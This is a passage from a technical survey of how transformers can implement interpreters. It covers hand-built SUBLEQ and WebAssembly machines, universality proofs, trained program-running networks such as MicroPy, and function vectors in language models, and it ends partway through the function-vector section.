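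An attention head fetches the contents of a column by comparing the pointer in the scratchpad with the labels of all the columns. Giannou and colleagues multiply the scores by a large constant, as Tracr does, so that the head reads almost entirely from the best match. But the head uses the same matrix for keys and queries, so the scratchpad matches itself as well as it matches the target. If the scratchpad contains u and the target contains v, the head returns the average, (u + v)/2. A feed-forward layer then doubles the average and subtracts u, which leaves v.

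Writing to memory uses the same comparison. The match is mutual, so the target column also receives (u + v)/2. A feed-forward layer there doubles this and subtracts v, which leaves u. A marker bit distinguishes scratchpad columns from the others, so a read changes only the scratchpad and a write changes only the memory.

### A computer with one instruction

Programmers have long known that a computer can make do with a single instruction if it is the right one. Giannou and colleagues use SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It has three parts, a, b and c, and it does the following:

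```
mem[b] = mem[b] - mem[a]
if mem[b] <= 0: go to instruction c
otherwise: go to the next instruction
```

One pass through the transformer carries out one SUBLEQ:

1. Fetch: a head compares the program counter with the column labels and copies the matching instruction into the scratchpad.
2. Read: attention uses the pointers a and b to copy the two values into the scratchpad.
3. Subtract: feed-forward layers flip every bit of mem[a] and add 1, which gives −mem[a] in the usual binary code for negative numbers. They then add mem[b].
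4. Write: attention copies the result into column b.
5. Branch: feed-forward layers work out the new value of the program counter.

The branch needs no attention. Suppose first that the result is a whole number x in a single entry of the grid. The network computes a flag, f = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The flag is 1 if x is zero or negative and 0 if x is positive. The SUBLEQ machine keeps its numbers in binary, so its flag depends on the sign bit and on whether all the bits are zero. Let p be the label of the next instruction in order and q the label of instruction c. The new counter, entry by entry, is

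2 ReLU(p − f) + 2 ReLU(q − (1 − f)) − 1.

When f is 1, the first term is zero for every entry and the rest reproduces q. When f is 0, the second term is zero and the rest reproduces p. The network therefore implements an "if" statement with two neurons per bit.

Addition takes two subtractions, because subtracting −3 is the same as adding 3. The program below adds the contents of cell A to cell B with the help of a third cell, Z, which starts at zero:

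```
1: SUBLEQ A, Z, 2
2: SUBLEQ Z, B, 3
3: SUBLEQ Z, Z, 4
```

With 3 in A and 4 in B, it runs as follows:

| Pass | Instruction | Subtraction | A | B | Z | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | SUBLEQ A, Z, 2 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | SUBLEQ Z, B, 3 | 4 − (−3) = 7 | 3 | 7 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | SUBLEQ Z, Z, 4 | −3 − (−3) = 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

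The sum is in B after the second pass, and the third pass resets Z so that other code can use it. The first and third passes both take the branch, but its target is the next instruction.

Changing one number in the input, so that instruction 3 is SUBLEQ Z, Z, 1, makes the program loop. The branch now returns the counter to 1 after every third pass, and B rises by 3 each time, from 7 to 10 to 13 and so on, until it exceeds the largest number the cell can represent. The weights don't change, so this is the simplest form of the swap test. It also satisfies the steps test, because the machine does more work by making more passes.

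### The general result

Giannou and colleagues prove that a looped transformer with nine layers and two attention heads can run any SUBLEQ program. The number of layers doesn't depend on the program. The width, meaning the number of entries in each column, grows with the number of bits in each stored integer and with the logarithm of the number of columns, since more columns need longer labels. Their version of SUBLEQ keeps instructions and data apart, unlike the original, and they prove it is still universal if memory is unlimited.

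Multiplying matrices with nothing but subtraction is slow, so they also define a more flexible instruction:

```
mem[c] = f(mem[a], mem[b])
if mem[flag] <= 0: go to instruction p
```

Here f is any function from a list that the designer has built into the weights. With a suitable list, 13 layers and one head are enough to invert matrices, run power iteration (a method of finding a matrix's dominant eigenvector), or train a small neural network whose weights are part of the input. The functions are fixed programs, and an interpreter calls them in whatever order the instructions specify. A real processor has the same structure, with fixed circuits for arithmetic and a general mechanism for sequencing them.

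Giannou and colleagues think models such as GPT-3 could conceivably have similar internal subroutines, which examples and instructions in the prompt could call like functions. They also warn that their way of choosing weights has nothing in common with how anyone trains a language model. Their transformer also differs from a standard language model in that it rewrites the entire grid on every pass and lets every column read from every other. A standard model has no such loop or editable memory. It can only add tokens to the end of a sequence, and each token can read only from itself and earlier ones.

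### A computer that can only append

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos et al., 2026), from the AI company Percepta, describes an interpreter that works within those restrictions. It runs WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C and C++ can compile to. The prompt contains the program, and the transformer generates the execution trace one token at a time. To compute 3 + 5, the program pushes 3 onto a stack (a list whose items are added and removed at the top), pushes 5, adds the top two items and outputs the result. The trace records 3, then 5, then 8, along with how each instruction changed the height of the stack.

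Nothing in the trace changes once the model has written it, so the model has to find the current contents of a memory cell by looking back to the last time the program wrote to it. The current height of the stack is the sum of all the changes to it so far. An attention head can help compute this sum by averaging the changes over the whole trace, because the average multiplied by the number of entries is the sum. In the example, the changes after the addition are +1, +1 and −1. Their average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives a height of 1.

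To look up a cell, a head must pick out one address from many. It scores each earlier entry by multiplying each component of the entry's key by the matching component of the current query and adding up the products. If keys and queries were single numbers, a positive query would always give the highest score to the largest key and a negative query to the smallest, so no query could select an address in the middle.

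Two numbers are enough. Give an entry with address j the key (2j, −j²), and give a request for address i the query (i, 1). The score is then

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

The first term is the same for every entry, and the second is zero at the right address and negative everywhere else. A request for address 3 produces these scores:

| Address j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (2, −1) | (4, −4) | (6, −9) | (8, −16) | (10, −25) |
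| Score for i = 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

The minus sign on j² is needed because with +j² the highest address would always get the highest score. Plotted as points, the keys lie on a parabola, and each query is a direction in which exactly one key lies furthest out.

This lookup method has two practical difficulties. First, the scores grow with i², but the winning score always beats its neighbours by only 1. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to 4,096², so a large memory needs higher precision. Second, a program may write to the same address many times. Those entries all have equal scores, so a head that averages ties would blend old values with new ones. A small bonus that increases with time would make the newest entry win, and keeping the total bonus below 1 would prevent entries at other addresses from winning instead.

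*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes a class of transformers based on exact lookup. It gives compilers in both directions between these transformers and programs for a word-RAM, an idealised computer whose memory consists of fixed-length binary words. A compiled transformer's running time is at most proportional to the number of bits in a word times the sum of the program's step count and output length. The transformer gets larger as the program gets longer, so the program is in the weights, as with Tracr. Getting an interpreter this way would require writing one as a word-RAM program and compiling it.

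### Why a lookup can be fast

A standard transformer computes a score for every earlier token each time it adds a new one. Over a million tokens, that comes to about 500 billion scores per attention head. A physical computer, by contrast, takes about the same time to read a memory cell however long the program has been running.

Tzamos avoids most of this work by replacing softmax with hard attention, in which a head reads only from the entry with the highest score. The scores in the table rise to a peak and then fall. If the entries are in order of address, a search can compare two neighbours in the middle, see which way the scores are rising, and discard the half without the peak. It repeats this on the remaining half until it finds the highest-scoring entry. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so searching a million entries takes about 20 rounds.

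The same idea works for any keys made of two numbers, which can be plotted as points. Only points on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points, can have the highest score for some query. The corners of the hull have a natural order, which makes a similar search possible, and the software updates the hull as new tokens arrive. Tzamos notes that the method extends to keys of three numbers but quickly loses its advantage in higher dimensions. It is not known whether exact softmax attention can be made equally fast.

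The interpreter is a very small transformer, with seven layers and 36 numbers at each position, split into pairs among 18 heads. It generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary CPU. Each WebAssembly instruction takes at most five tokens, so the interpreter runs at least 6,000 instructions per second, which is far slower than running them directly on the CPU but fast enough for real programs. It ran a Sudoku solver that got every puzzle right on the benchmarks Tzamos used and solved a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes. Compilation software generated the network's weights to implement WebAssembly, so the network can execute the solver's instructions correctly without having learned to solve Sudoku.

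### Where the program and the state are kept

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) made the design of Giannou and colleagues more practical. It runs 22 instructions, including SUBLEQ, in eight layers. By Turkcan's count, the original needed ten layers, three of them for subtraction, to run one instruction, though Giannou and colleagues give the total as nine. Loom subtracts in a single layer, which Turkcan checked on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

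The other 21 instructions need no arithmetic layers of their own. An early layer prepares two numbers whose difference is the instruction's result, and the shared subtraction layer subtracts them. To copy a value, for example, it subtracts zero. The first 32 columns are scratchpad, so an ordinary instruction never needs to use them as the address a. Loom therefore treats a value of a below 32 as the code for one of the extra instructions.

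The last layer corrects errors. Soft attention never reads from exactly one column, so the stored bits drift away from +1 and −1. A drifting bit in the program counter would eventually send the machine to the wrong instruction. After every step, the layer resets any value within 0.1 of +1 or −1 to exactly that number.

The standard version of Loom has 4.7 million parameters and a grid of 1,024 columns, 928 of which are for instructions. Turkcan's compiler translates a subset of C into Loom's instruction set. Its compiled programs include a playable Snake game of 210 instructions and a Sudoku solver of 284. A C program can therefore run on either Loom or Percepta's interpreter, although the two keep track of the running program differently.

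| | Giannou and colleagues | Tzamos | Turkcan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | SUBLEQ | WebAssembly | 22 instructions |
| Layers | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Where the program is | Columns of the grid | Tokens in the sequence | Columns of the grid |
| Where the state is | In the grid, overwritten at each step | In a trace that keeps growing | In the grid, overwritten at each step |
| Cost of one step | Fixed for a given grid | Grows with the logarithm of the trace length | Fixed for a given grid |

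Neither Loom's weights nor those of Percepta's interpreter depend on the program, although Turkcan lists this as one of Loom's distinguishing features. The important difference is in how they handle state. Loom never slows down, but it can't run a program with more instructions than it has columns for, and it leaves no record of earlier states. Percepta's interpreter leaves a complete record in its output, which would make it much easier to audit.

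All three designs keep the interpreter I in the weights and put the program p and its data x in separate parts of the input. They pass the four tests for an interpreter because their designers built them to. They show that attention and feed-forward layers can implement an interpreter, which rules out one possible argument against interpreters in language models. Fetching an instruction takes one attention head and a conditional jump takes a few feed-forward neurons, so a network with 96 layers has ample room for both.

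### Machines inside pretrained language models

These interpreters are built in transformers that contain nothing else. In 2026 several people wrote machinery into existing language models, where it has to share the residual stream with everything the model has learned.

The programmer Divyansh Agrawal compiled a 32-bit processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters. The processor, called Qwenputer, uses RISC-V, an instruction set that real chips also use. A later version, QwenPU, adds a unit for vector arithmetic and can run a second language model as a C program. The second model, stories260K, has 260,000 parameters and writes children's stories. It runs very slowly because Qwen has to process about 53,000 tokens for each token of the story. Willison (2026) reported that Qwenputer inspired Drew Breunig to build a working emulator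 for Nintendo console hardware.

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, tried to avoid that overhead by leaving out the processor. They trained a small story generator that predicts one character at a time and compiled it into 40 new layers in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The main obstacle was Qwen's 16-bit number format, which can represent every whole number up to 256 but skips some beyond that, so larger sums could come out slightly wrong. Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained the generator with whole-number weights and neurons that are either on or off, and kept the range of every sum small. Each neuron switches on when its input z reaches a threshold θ, which two of Qwen's units can reproduce exactly by computing ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ).

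The new layers output exactly zero on ordinary text, and a flag turns off the contribution of Qwen's own layers on story characters. To decide which model should respond, a separate program asks Qwen whether the user wants a story and compares its scores for "yes" and "no". The program chose correctly for 56 of 60 messages. Its mistakes included sending a question about the Eiffel Tower to the story generator.

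Chawla and Dhiman compared the compiled generator with a stand-alone version, and the two produced identical text in runs of 300 characters, both on their own and in the middle of a conversation. The additions barely changed Qwen's predictions on 16 prompts, and 15 of the 16 continuations were word-for-word the same as before. These samples are small, but the design gives independent reasons to expect agreement. The generator's stories are poor and lose track of their characters within a few sentences.

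Both projects put one language model inside another, but only QwenPU contains an interpreter. Its processor can run any network that fits in its memory. The layers that Chawla and Dhiman added can run only the generator they were made from, so they are a fixed program. QwenPU needs about 25,000 Qwen tokens per character, while the compiled generator needs one. Chawla and Dhiman estimate that each token accounts for about six of the inner model's weight operations in QwenPU and 1.26 million in their generator. The comparison isn't exact, because the inner models differ, and stories260K is better at predicting text.

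An interpreter may need fewer weights than dedicated machinery, but it takes many more steps to run each procedure, and a language model has a limited number of layers. For an ability that a model uses constantly, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, training would probably produce dedicated machinery even if an interpreter were available.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, also wrote circuits for exact computation into pretrained models, but they are more limited than the title suggests. They add, subtract and multiply numbers of up to six digits and evaluate short logical expressions. They can't read a stored program or loop, so they amount to a small set of fixed programs. The work is still useful evidence about whether exact computation is possible inside a real language model with layer normalisation, which Tracr leaves out. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream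 by an unpredictable factor, so Sah's circuits keep a reference value of known size next to each number. Both are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, and a bank of neurons recovers the number from it.

Sah tested the circuits in Qwen 3.5 4B and in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B on 1,200 arithmetic problems. The share of correct answers rose from 47.3% to 99.5% in Qwen and from 15.7% to 97.1% in Granite. Neither model got worse on 4,392 questions from reasoning and long-document benchmarks, and the circuits never switched on in 11,134 passages where they should have stayed off. However, rounding the circuits' weights to eight or four bits, a common way to save memory, ruins the arithmetic, although rounding only the rest of the model's weights does little harm.

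All of this machinery occupies layers or dimensions that its designers added, so its presence isn't evidence of what Qwen or Granite had already learned. For comparison, Sah fine-tuned both models on 12,800 arithmetic examples, using about six million trainable parameters, several times the number of nonzero weights in the circuits. On the same test, the fine-tuned models scored 61.7% (Qwen) and 42.2% (Granite), while the models with circuits scored 99.7% and 96.7%. Having enough parameters for a fixed program as simple as six-digit arithmetic therefore did not guarantee that the models would learn it, though the fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps and longer training might have done much better.

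## Running any program, and learning to run programs

The hand-built interpreters all have to repeat some computation, because one pass through a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps.

### What one pass can compute

Complexity theorists describe this limit using logic circuits, which are networks of simple gates, unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a result by Merrill and Sabharwal for transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Logic circuits in the class TC⁰ can compute anything that such a transformer computes in one pass. The depth of these circuits (the longest path from input to output) stays the same for any input length, and the number of gates grows at most as a power of the input length. The gates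 are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which is true when more than half of its inputs are true.

Logic circuits can add numbers of any length in constant depth, even though a carry can travel from the last digit all the way to the first. A carry reaches a given position only if some position to its right produces one and every position in between passes it on. A circuit can check all these possibilities at once, in a few layers of gates. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) is therefore wrong to list multi-digit addition among the things that constant depth rules out. Zhou and colleagues' networks failed at long additions because of what they had learned, not because they had too few layers.

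No single pass through a network can run every program. Each step of a program can depend on the result of the last, and a program can go on for any number of steps, but a pass always ends at the final layer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) collects early measurements of how this limit affects language models. In one from 2021, a model with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working, and 5.2% when researchers fine-tuned it to answer directly. In another 2021 measurement, OpenAI's Codex wrote programs that chained simple text operations, and its success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation.

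Generating text removes the limit because each new token becomes input to the next pass. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any logic circuit with T gates by writing T intermediate tokens. This is plausible because the gates can be listed so that each one comes after the gates it depends on, and the transformer can write their values in that order, one per token. To produce each token, attention fetches the gate's inputs and a feed-forward layer combines them.

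Transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if there is no limit on the number of tokens. Pérez and colleagues gave the best-known proof in 2021, using one generated token for each step of the machine. Their transformer needs numbers of unlimited precision, and they note that fixed precision would not be enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the theory also treats the input as unlimited in length, whereas a real model has a fixed context window of, for example, 256,000 tokens.

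Most of these theorems prove something weaker than the claim that transformers can contain interpreters. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) summarises the earlier results as showing that, for a given Turing machine, there is a transformer that simulates it. Each transformer may therefore be a fixed program. A 2025 proof comes closer to an interpreter, since it uses a single transformer of fixed size and puts the program in the prompt. All these results show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Jiang and colleagues, cited in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), partly address this by proving that transformers can be Turing-complete even when they must be learnable from short examples, but their learning procedure is idealised.

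### A universal computer from 1,857 rules

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that an actual language model is computationally universal by reducing the question to a finite number of checks.

Their proof uses a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. Suppose the rule for "ab" outputs c, and the rule for any other pair outputs the first symbol of the pair. Starting from "dabe", the system does the following:

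| Step | Pair it reads | Symbol it adds | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | da | d | abed |
| 2 | ab | c | bedc |
| 3 | be | b | edcb |
| 4 | ed | e | dcbe |

After four steps the string has gone all the way round, and the a in front of the b has become a c. The string is like a loop of tape moving past a fixed point, where the rules edit it.

Lewandowski and colleagues compiled a known universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two symbols, into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. Fourteen of the rules output two symbols, which lengthens the string and so provides more memory. The rest output one. The starting string contains both the program for the machine to run and the program's data.

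A language model can replace the rule table. Software shows the model the first two symbols of the string, appends its answer to the end and moves along by one symbol. If the model gives the right answer for all 1,857 pairs, every step will be right, however long the computation runs. Testing every pair is therefore enough to prove that the model and the software together make a universal computer.

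Lewandowski and colleagues used Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights Meta has released. They wrote each symbol as a pair of tokens and put all the rules in the system prompt, the text that comes before every input. An automated search kept revising the prompt, using the rules the model had got wrong, until the model got every rule right. They always took the model's most probable next token, so the result is repeatable.

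The model only finds a pair of symbols in a list and copies out the answer, while the software supplies the memory and the repetition. The system would be just as universal if a table with 1,857 rows replaced the model. The result does show that Llama 4 can follow a long list of arbitrary rules without error. However, Lewandowski and colleagues searched for a prompt for this particular list and did not test whether the same wording would work for another.

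### Universality without training

Lewandowski and colleagues then did the same with untrained networks, whose weights they set at random and froze. In place of a system prompt, they trained a codebook, which assigns a vector to each symbol. The random network receives the vectors for two symbols and produces another vector, and the nearest entry in the codebook gives the answer. They tried an attention network, a recurrent network and a third design that updates a small set of weights as it reads. With vectors of 64 numbers, they found a codebook that worked for all 1,857 rules in each of 30 random initialisations of each design.

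Universality is therefore no evidence that training has given a network an interpreter, because networks have it before training. The codebook was trained, though, and it is certainly responsible for a large part of this ability. Every training update used all 1,857 rules, so the network never had to handle a rule that the codebook had not been fitted to. The codebook also has plenty of room for the whole rule table, which takes about 15,000 bits to write down, while the codebook contains about 16,000 numbers, each many bits long. The network still has to mix the vectors of two symbols, because the codebook gives vectors to single symbols and the rules depend on pairs. But it only has to mix them in some sufficiently complicated way, which a random network does.

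Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, proved a theorem about transformers that have only attention layers. If the vectors are long enough, almost any random choice of weights gives a transformer that can imitate every smaller transformer of a given shape, with changes only to the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. The new embedding encodes the smaller transformer's weights. The theorem therefore explicitly separates the interpreter I, which is the random layers, from the program p, which is the embedding.

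The price is the length of the vectors. In these transformers, information passes through one head in each layer, so H heads and L layers give H^L possible routes, and the construction reserves a block of the embedding for each route. For more than one head, the length it needs is

m = 2H(H^L − 1)d/(H − 1) + H^L d_in,

where d is the size of each head and d_in is the length of the smaller transformer's vectors. A network with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, with d = 64 and d_in = 768, so m comes to about eight quadrillion. Liu and colleagues also proved that any method which copies the attention patterns exactly needs more than H^(L/2) numbers, or about three million here. An embedding of that size contains far more than a program's text.

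Networks of ordinary size are enough for small tasks. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) had already trained only the first and last layers of random transformers and found they could perform many basic tasks. Liu and colleagues did the same for bracket checking and multi-stage lookups, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

The objection about the codebook is therefore correct. But if a codebook and a loop can turn any network that mixes its inputs into a universal computer, we still learn very little about a trained model's weights from finding that it is universal.

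Lewandowski and colleagues argue that training can add programmability. A user can direct Llama 4 with a list of rules in ordinary text, whereas directing a random network requires an optimiser and access to its input vectors. They also argue that when a language model fails at a task, the problem is the prompt, not the model's computational limits, since some prompt exists for any computable behaviour. This is true only in a sense that has little practical use, because the guaranteed prompt may be a long program for a tiny Turing machine, which the model would run two symbols at a time. If a model can't add two long numbers when asked to, it hasn't learned an adequate way of adding, even though someone could use it to simulate an adding machine.

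### Training a network to run MicroPy

Researchers have been trying for at least ten years to train interpreters. In 2016, Reed and de Freitas introduced the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a recurrent network with a learned memory of programs and a separate interface for each kind of task. Later versions improved it by adding recursion and search. But Xu and colleagues point out that it worked only for functions its designers had chosen in advance. Their MicroPy network has a standard transformer architecture and takes its programs from the prompt.

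MicroPy has very little built in. A program can test a condition, compare two objects, check for, read or change an attribute of an object, do two things in order, or try something and undo its effects if it fails. Programs can also define procedures, which can call themselves. MicroPy has no built-in numbers. A binary number is a chain of objects, each with one attribute for its bit and another that points to the next object, so even addition has to be written as a MicroPy program.

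Each step of a run is either a lookup in the context, called a retrieval, or a rewrite. Suppose the prompt defines `not_(p)` as `If(p, false, true)` and asks for `not_(true)`. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the steps are:

| Step | What the network does | What remains to be evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves the definition of `not_` and records that p is true | `If(p, false, true)` |
| 2 | Retrieves the value of p | `If(true, false, true)` |
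| 3 | Rewrites the conditional | `false` |
| 4 | Ends the call and returns the result | `false` |

The record that p is true is called a stack frame. If another procedure with its own variable p called `not_`, there would be two frames, and the network would have to read the newer one. The network must also find the latest value of any attribute the program has changed.

A long program would soon fill the context window with text from finished steps. Xu and colleagues avoid this with PENCIL, a method that Yang and colleagues published in 2025. The network writes a call marker when it begins a sub-computation, and an arrow, the result and a return marker when it finishes. Software then deletes the markers and the working, leaving the text before the call followed by the result. In the example, the frame and the conditional disappear and only "false" remains. The context therefore grows with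 the amount of information the program needs at one time, not with the number of steps it has taken.

The training data came from two generators. One writes random programs, runs them and turns each step into an example. The other starts from a situation that random programs rarely reach, such as a particular nesting of unfinished calls, and builds a program that reaches it. Xu and colleagues trained a transformer with 10 layers and 59.5 million parameters on about 500 billion tokens of these examples. Training took roughly a week on eight GPUs.

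The network scored perfectly on 252 human-written programs, which took 224,708 steps in total. The programs covered six tasks: copying, flipping, adding and multiplying binary numbers, and checking and solving small logic puzzles. The network needs this accuracy because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. A network that made a mistake in one step out of 10,000 would complete the longest run, of 7,552 steps, correctly less than half the time.

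### What the loop and the training data contribute

The network has to work out from the context which expression comes next, which rule applies to it and where the necessary information is, because the surrounding software does not choose the next step. This is much more than the lookup that Llama 4 performs for the Lag system, and it includes most of the parts of an interpreter. The missing part is repeated execution, which comes from outside any single pass, as it does in the hand-built looped machines.

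The loop also explains how the network could handle whole runs about 60 times longer than those in its training data. No individual step was unusually long, because the longest context in the tests was 2,197 tokens, well within the 4,096 that the network was trained on. Hou and colleagues used the same principle in *Turing Programs* (2024), where a network makes small changes to a copy of the previous state, but they trained a separate model for each task. A network that runs only one fixed program can therefore handle long runs too. The stronger evidence for an interpreter in MicroPy is that one set of weights ran six different tasks from their definitions alone.

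The training data covered every kind of step that the tests required. This is not a flaw in itself, because a human-written interpreter also has a finite list of rules and gets its generality from combining them. But two experiments with less complete training data suggest that the network learned narrower rules than a programmer would write.

In the first experiment, the training data contained no procedures without arguments. On a program that used one, the network got 7 tokens wrong across 3,544 steps, all where the program called that procedure. A person who understood calls with one, two or three arguments would have no trouble with a call that had none. In the second experiment, the network had to copy a list of 52 changes to objects, longer than any in its training data. It kept the format correct but replaced one object's name with another's, so the step looked valid but was wrong.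 Both errors disappeared when the generators included such cases. The network seems to have learned a set of well-practised operations that it can combine freely, but it has limited ability to extend any one of them.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge other limits besides the small context window. They trained the network only once, it knows only a fixed set of object names, and they did not test other programming languages. Their evidence is also behavioural, since they did not look inside the weights for the lookup or the variable binding.

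Xu and colleagues did give the same kind of steps to Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, along with MicroPy's source code. It chose to write its own simulator and got 72.6% of 996 steps exactly right. Most errors arose where the simulator departed from MicroPy's rules. Xu and colleagues caution that this is not a comparison of ability, since the model could easily have solved the underlying arithmetic and logic puzzles with other tools.

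### Learning from the output of unknown programs

The MicroPy network is given the program it has to run, whereas *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to continue a program's output without being given the program. A perfect solution would be Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of every program that could have produced the data so far, giving a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If the shortest program that produces a sequence is N bits long, this method makes fewer than N mistakes before it predicts everything correctly. No computer can carry it out in full, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop.

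Grau-Moya and colleagues hoped that a network could learn to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a universal language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. A network that did this perfectly would act as though it had inferred the possible programs and run them all.

Larger networks predicted better, and transformers trained on these data became slightly more accurate on 15 other algorithmic tasks. The largest transformer also matched the best possible predictor on a simpler family of sources for which that predictor is known. But transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did poorly on sequences of 1,024. Grau-Moya and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that the networks are universal. A network may also predict well by using many partial patterns, without any mechanism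 that runs programs.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, October 2026) bounds the prediction error of a network that is only close to the ideal predictor. Let η be the gap between the network's average training loss and the best possible loss, and let w be the weight of a particular program among all those that generate the data. Ignoring constant factors, the ideal predictor's total error on that program is at most log(1/w). The network's error can be greater by as much as η/w, but the weighted average of this extra error over all programs is at most about 0.69η.

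The gap between these bounds can be very large. If η is 0.001 and the program has a weight w of one in a billion, then log(1/w) is about 30 but η/w is a million. Li and Teng prove that such failures are possible by taking an ideal predictor and making it guess at random after an opening that one program always produces and hardly any others do. The change barely affects the average because the opening is so rare, but it ruins predictions for that program. This doesn't show that training tends to produce such a predictor, but it is a reason to distrust average accuracy as evidence that a network can run any program.

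Li and Teng's analysis also suggests a remedy, which is to draw a fraction λ of the training data from an important family of programs. The bound for that family then depends on λ instead of on how rare the family originally was. MicroPy's second generator is similarly designed to produce situations that random programs seldom reach.

### Networks that learn the language as well

MicroPy's designers chose its instructions, but the Neural Language Interpreter in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* learns its own from examples of inputs and outputs. One network, the inductor, takes a few examples and produces a program in learned tokens, which a shared execution network then runs.

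In one experiment, the task was to shift a sequence of 20 items to the left by one to five places. The system used token 231 for a shift of one and token 476 for a shift of two, and wrote a shift of five as 231, 476, 476, rather than using a separate token for each distance. The training did not specify this decomposition, but it did penalise programs for using many different tokens.

The inductor was poor at writing programs unlike those in training. The system therefore has a second stage, which uses gradient descent to adjust the program until it reproduces the examples, leaving the weights alone. The effect on unfamiliar tasks was dramatic:

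| Training tasks | Test tasks | Accuracy with the inductor's program | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of 1 to 5 | Shifts of 6 to 10 | 0% | 99% |
| Shifts of 7 to 9 | Shifts of 1 to 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Single operations | Two operations in a row | 17% | 91% |

Since the search changes only the program, the execution network must already have been able to run these programs. The system passes the swap and composition tests, and the amount of computation it does grows with the length of the program. Testing only the first attempt would have missed this. When a network fails on a new task, it may have no interpreter, or it may have one and fail to give it the right program.

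The designers built repeated execution and discrete tokens into this interpreter, so training did not produce it unaided. Removing either one reduced accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 97% to between 1% and 5%. The language is also limited to lists of instructions without branches. An instruction can't take a number as an argument, so a program can express "shift by k" only by repetition.

In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) store programs as weights. A user describes a function in plain English, such as deciding whether an email is urgent. An off-the-shelf language model with four billion parameters rewrites the description more clearly and adds a few examples. A second model of the same size, the compiler, produces an adapter, which is a set of small changes applied on top of another model's fixed weights. That other model, which Zhang and colleagues call the interpreter,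 is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the rewritten description and the user's input with the adapter in place.

Each adapter takes up 23 megabytes and contains about 38.5 million numbers, which the compiler produces by mixing 64 shared patterns for each type of weight matrix. The interpreter has 28 layers, each with seven types of matrix, and each adapted matrix needs two mixtures, so about 25,000 mixing coefficients determine the adapter. Because the compiler has learned to set these coefficients, it can compile a new function in a couple of seconds without further training.

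On a benchmark of functions not in the training data, the small model got 73.78% of answers exactly right with adapters and 9.84% with an ordinary prompt. Qwen3-32B, a model more than 50 times larger, scored 68.70% when prompted. The small model scored 58.4% when fine-tuned on the same data with one set of weights for all functions, so a separate adapter for each function does help. The advantage over the large model may be partly due to the benchmark, which came from the same source as the training data. On 1,618 user-submitted descriptions, the two scored about the same, at 50.68% and 51.85%.

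This system fits the term "interpreter" more loosely than the others do. It does well on novelty, and swapping the adapter changes the function. But an adapter changes the machinery that processes the input, whereas a MicroPy definition is data that unchanged machinery reads. With its adapter in place, the system is much like a small model fine-tuned for one task. The amount of computation also doesn't grow with the number of steps in a stored procedure, except when the model writes a longer answer. Zhang and colleagues combine ten compiled functions into a system for choosing and calling software tools, but each function has its own adapter, and they don't try to join two adapters into one longer program.

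## How a language model stores a task it is given in the prompt

Designers chose where each of these trained interpreters would keep its program. Nobody makes that choice for an ordinary language model, but it can still learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt and apply it to new inputs. If it does this with an interpreter, its activations should contain a representation of the program after it reads the examples. Copying that representation into a run without the examples should then produce the same behaviour.

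### Copying a task out of a prompt

Given "hot: cold, up: down, dark:", a capable language model will usually answer "light". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this kind of ability to a small number of attention heads. They extract a vector for the task as follows:

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts and average what each head writes to the residual stream at the last token.
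2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer follow a rule. Run the model again, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, these are 10 of the 448 heads.
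4. Add up the average outputs of those heads on antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.

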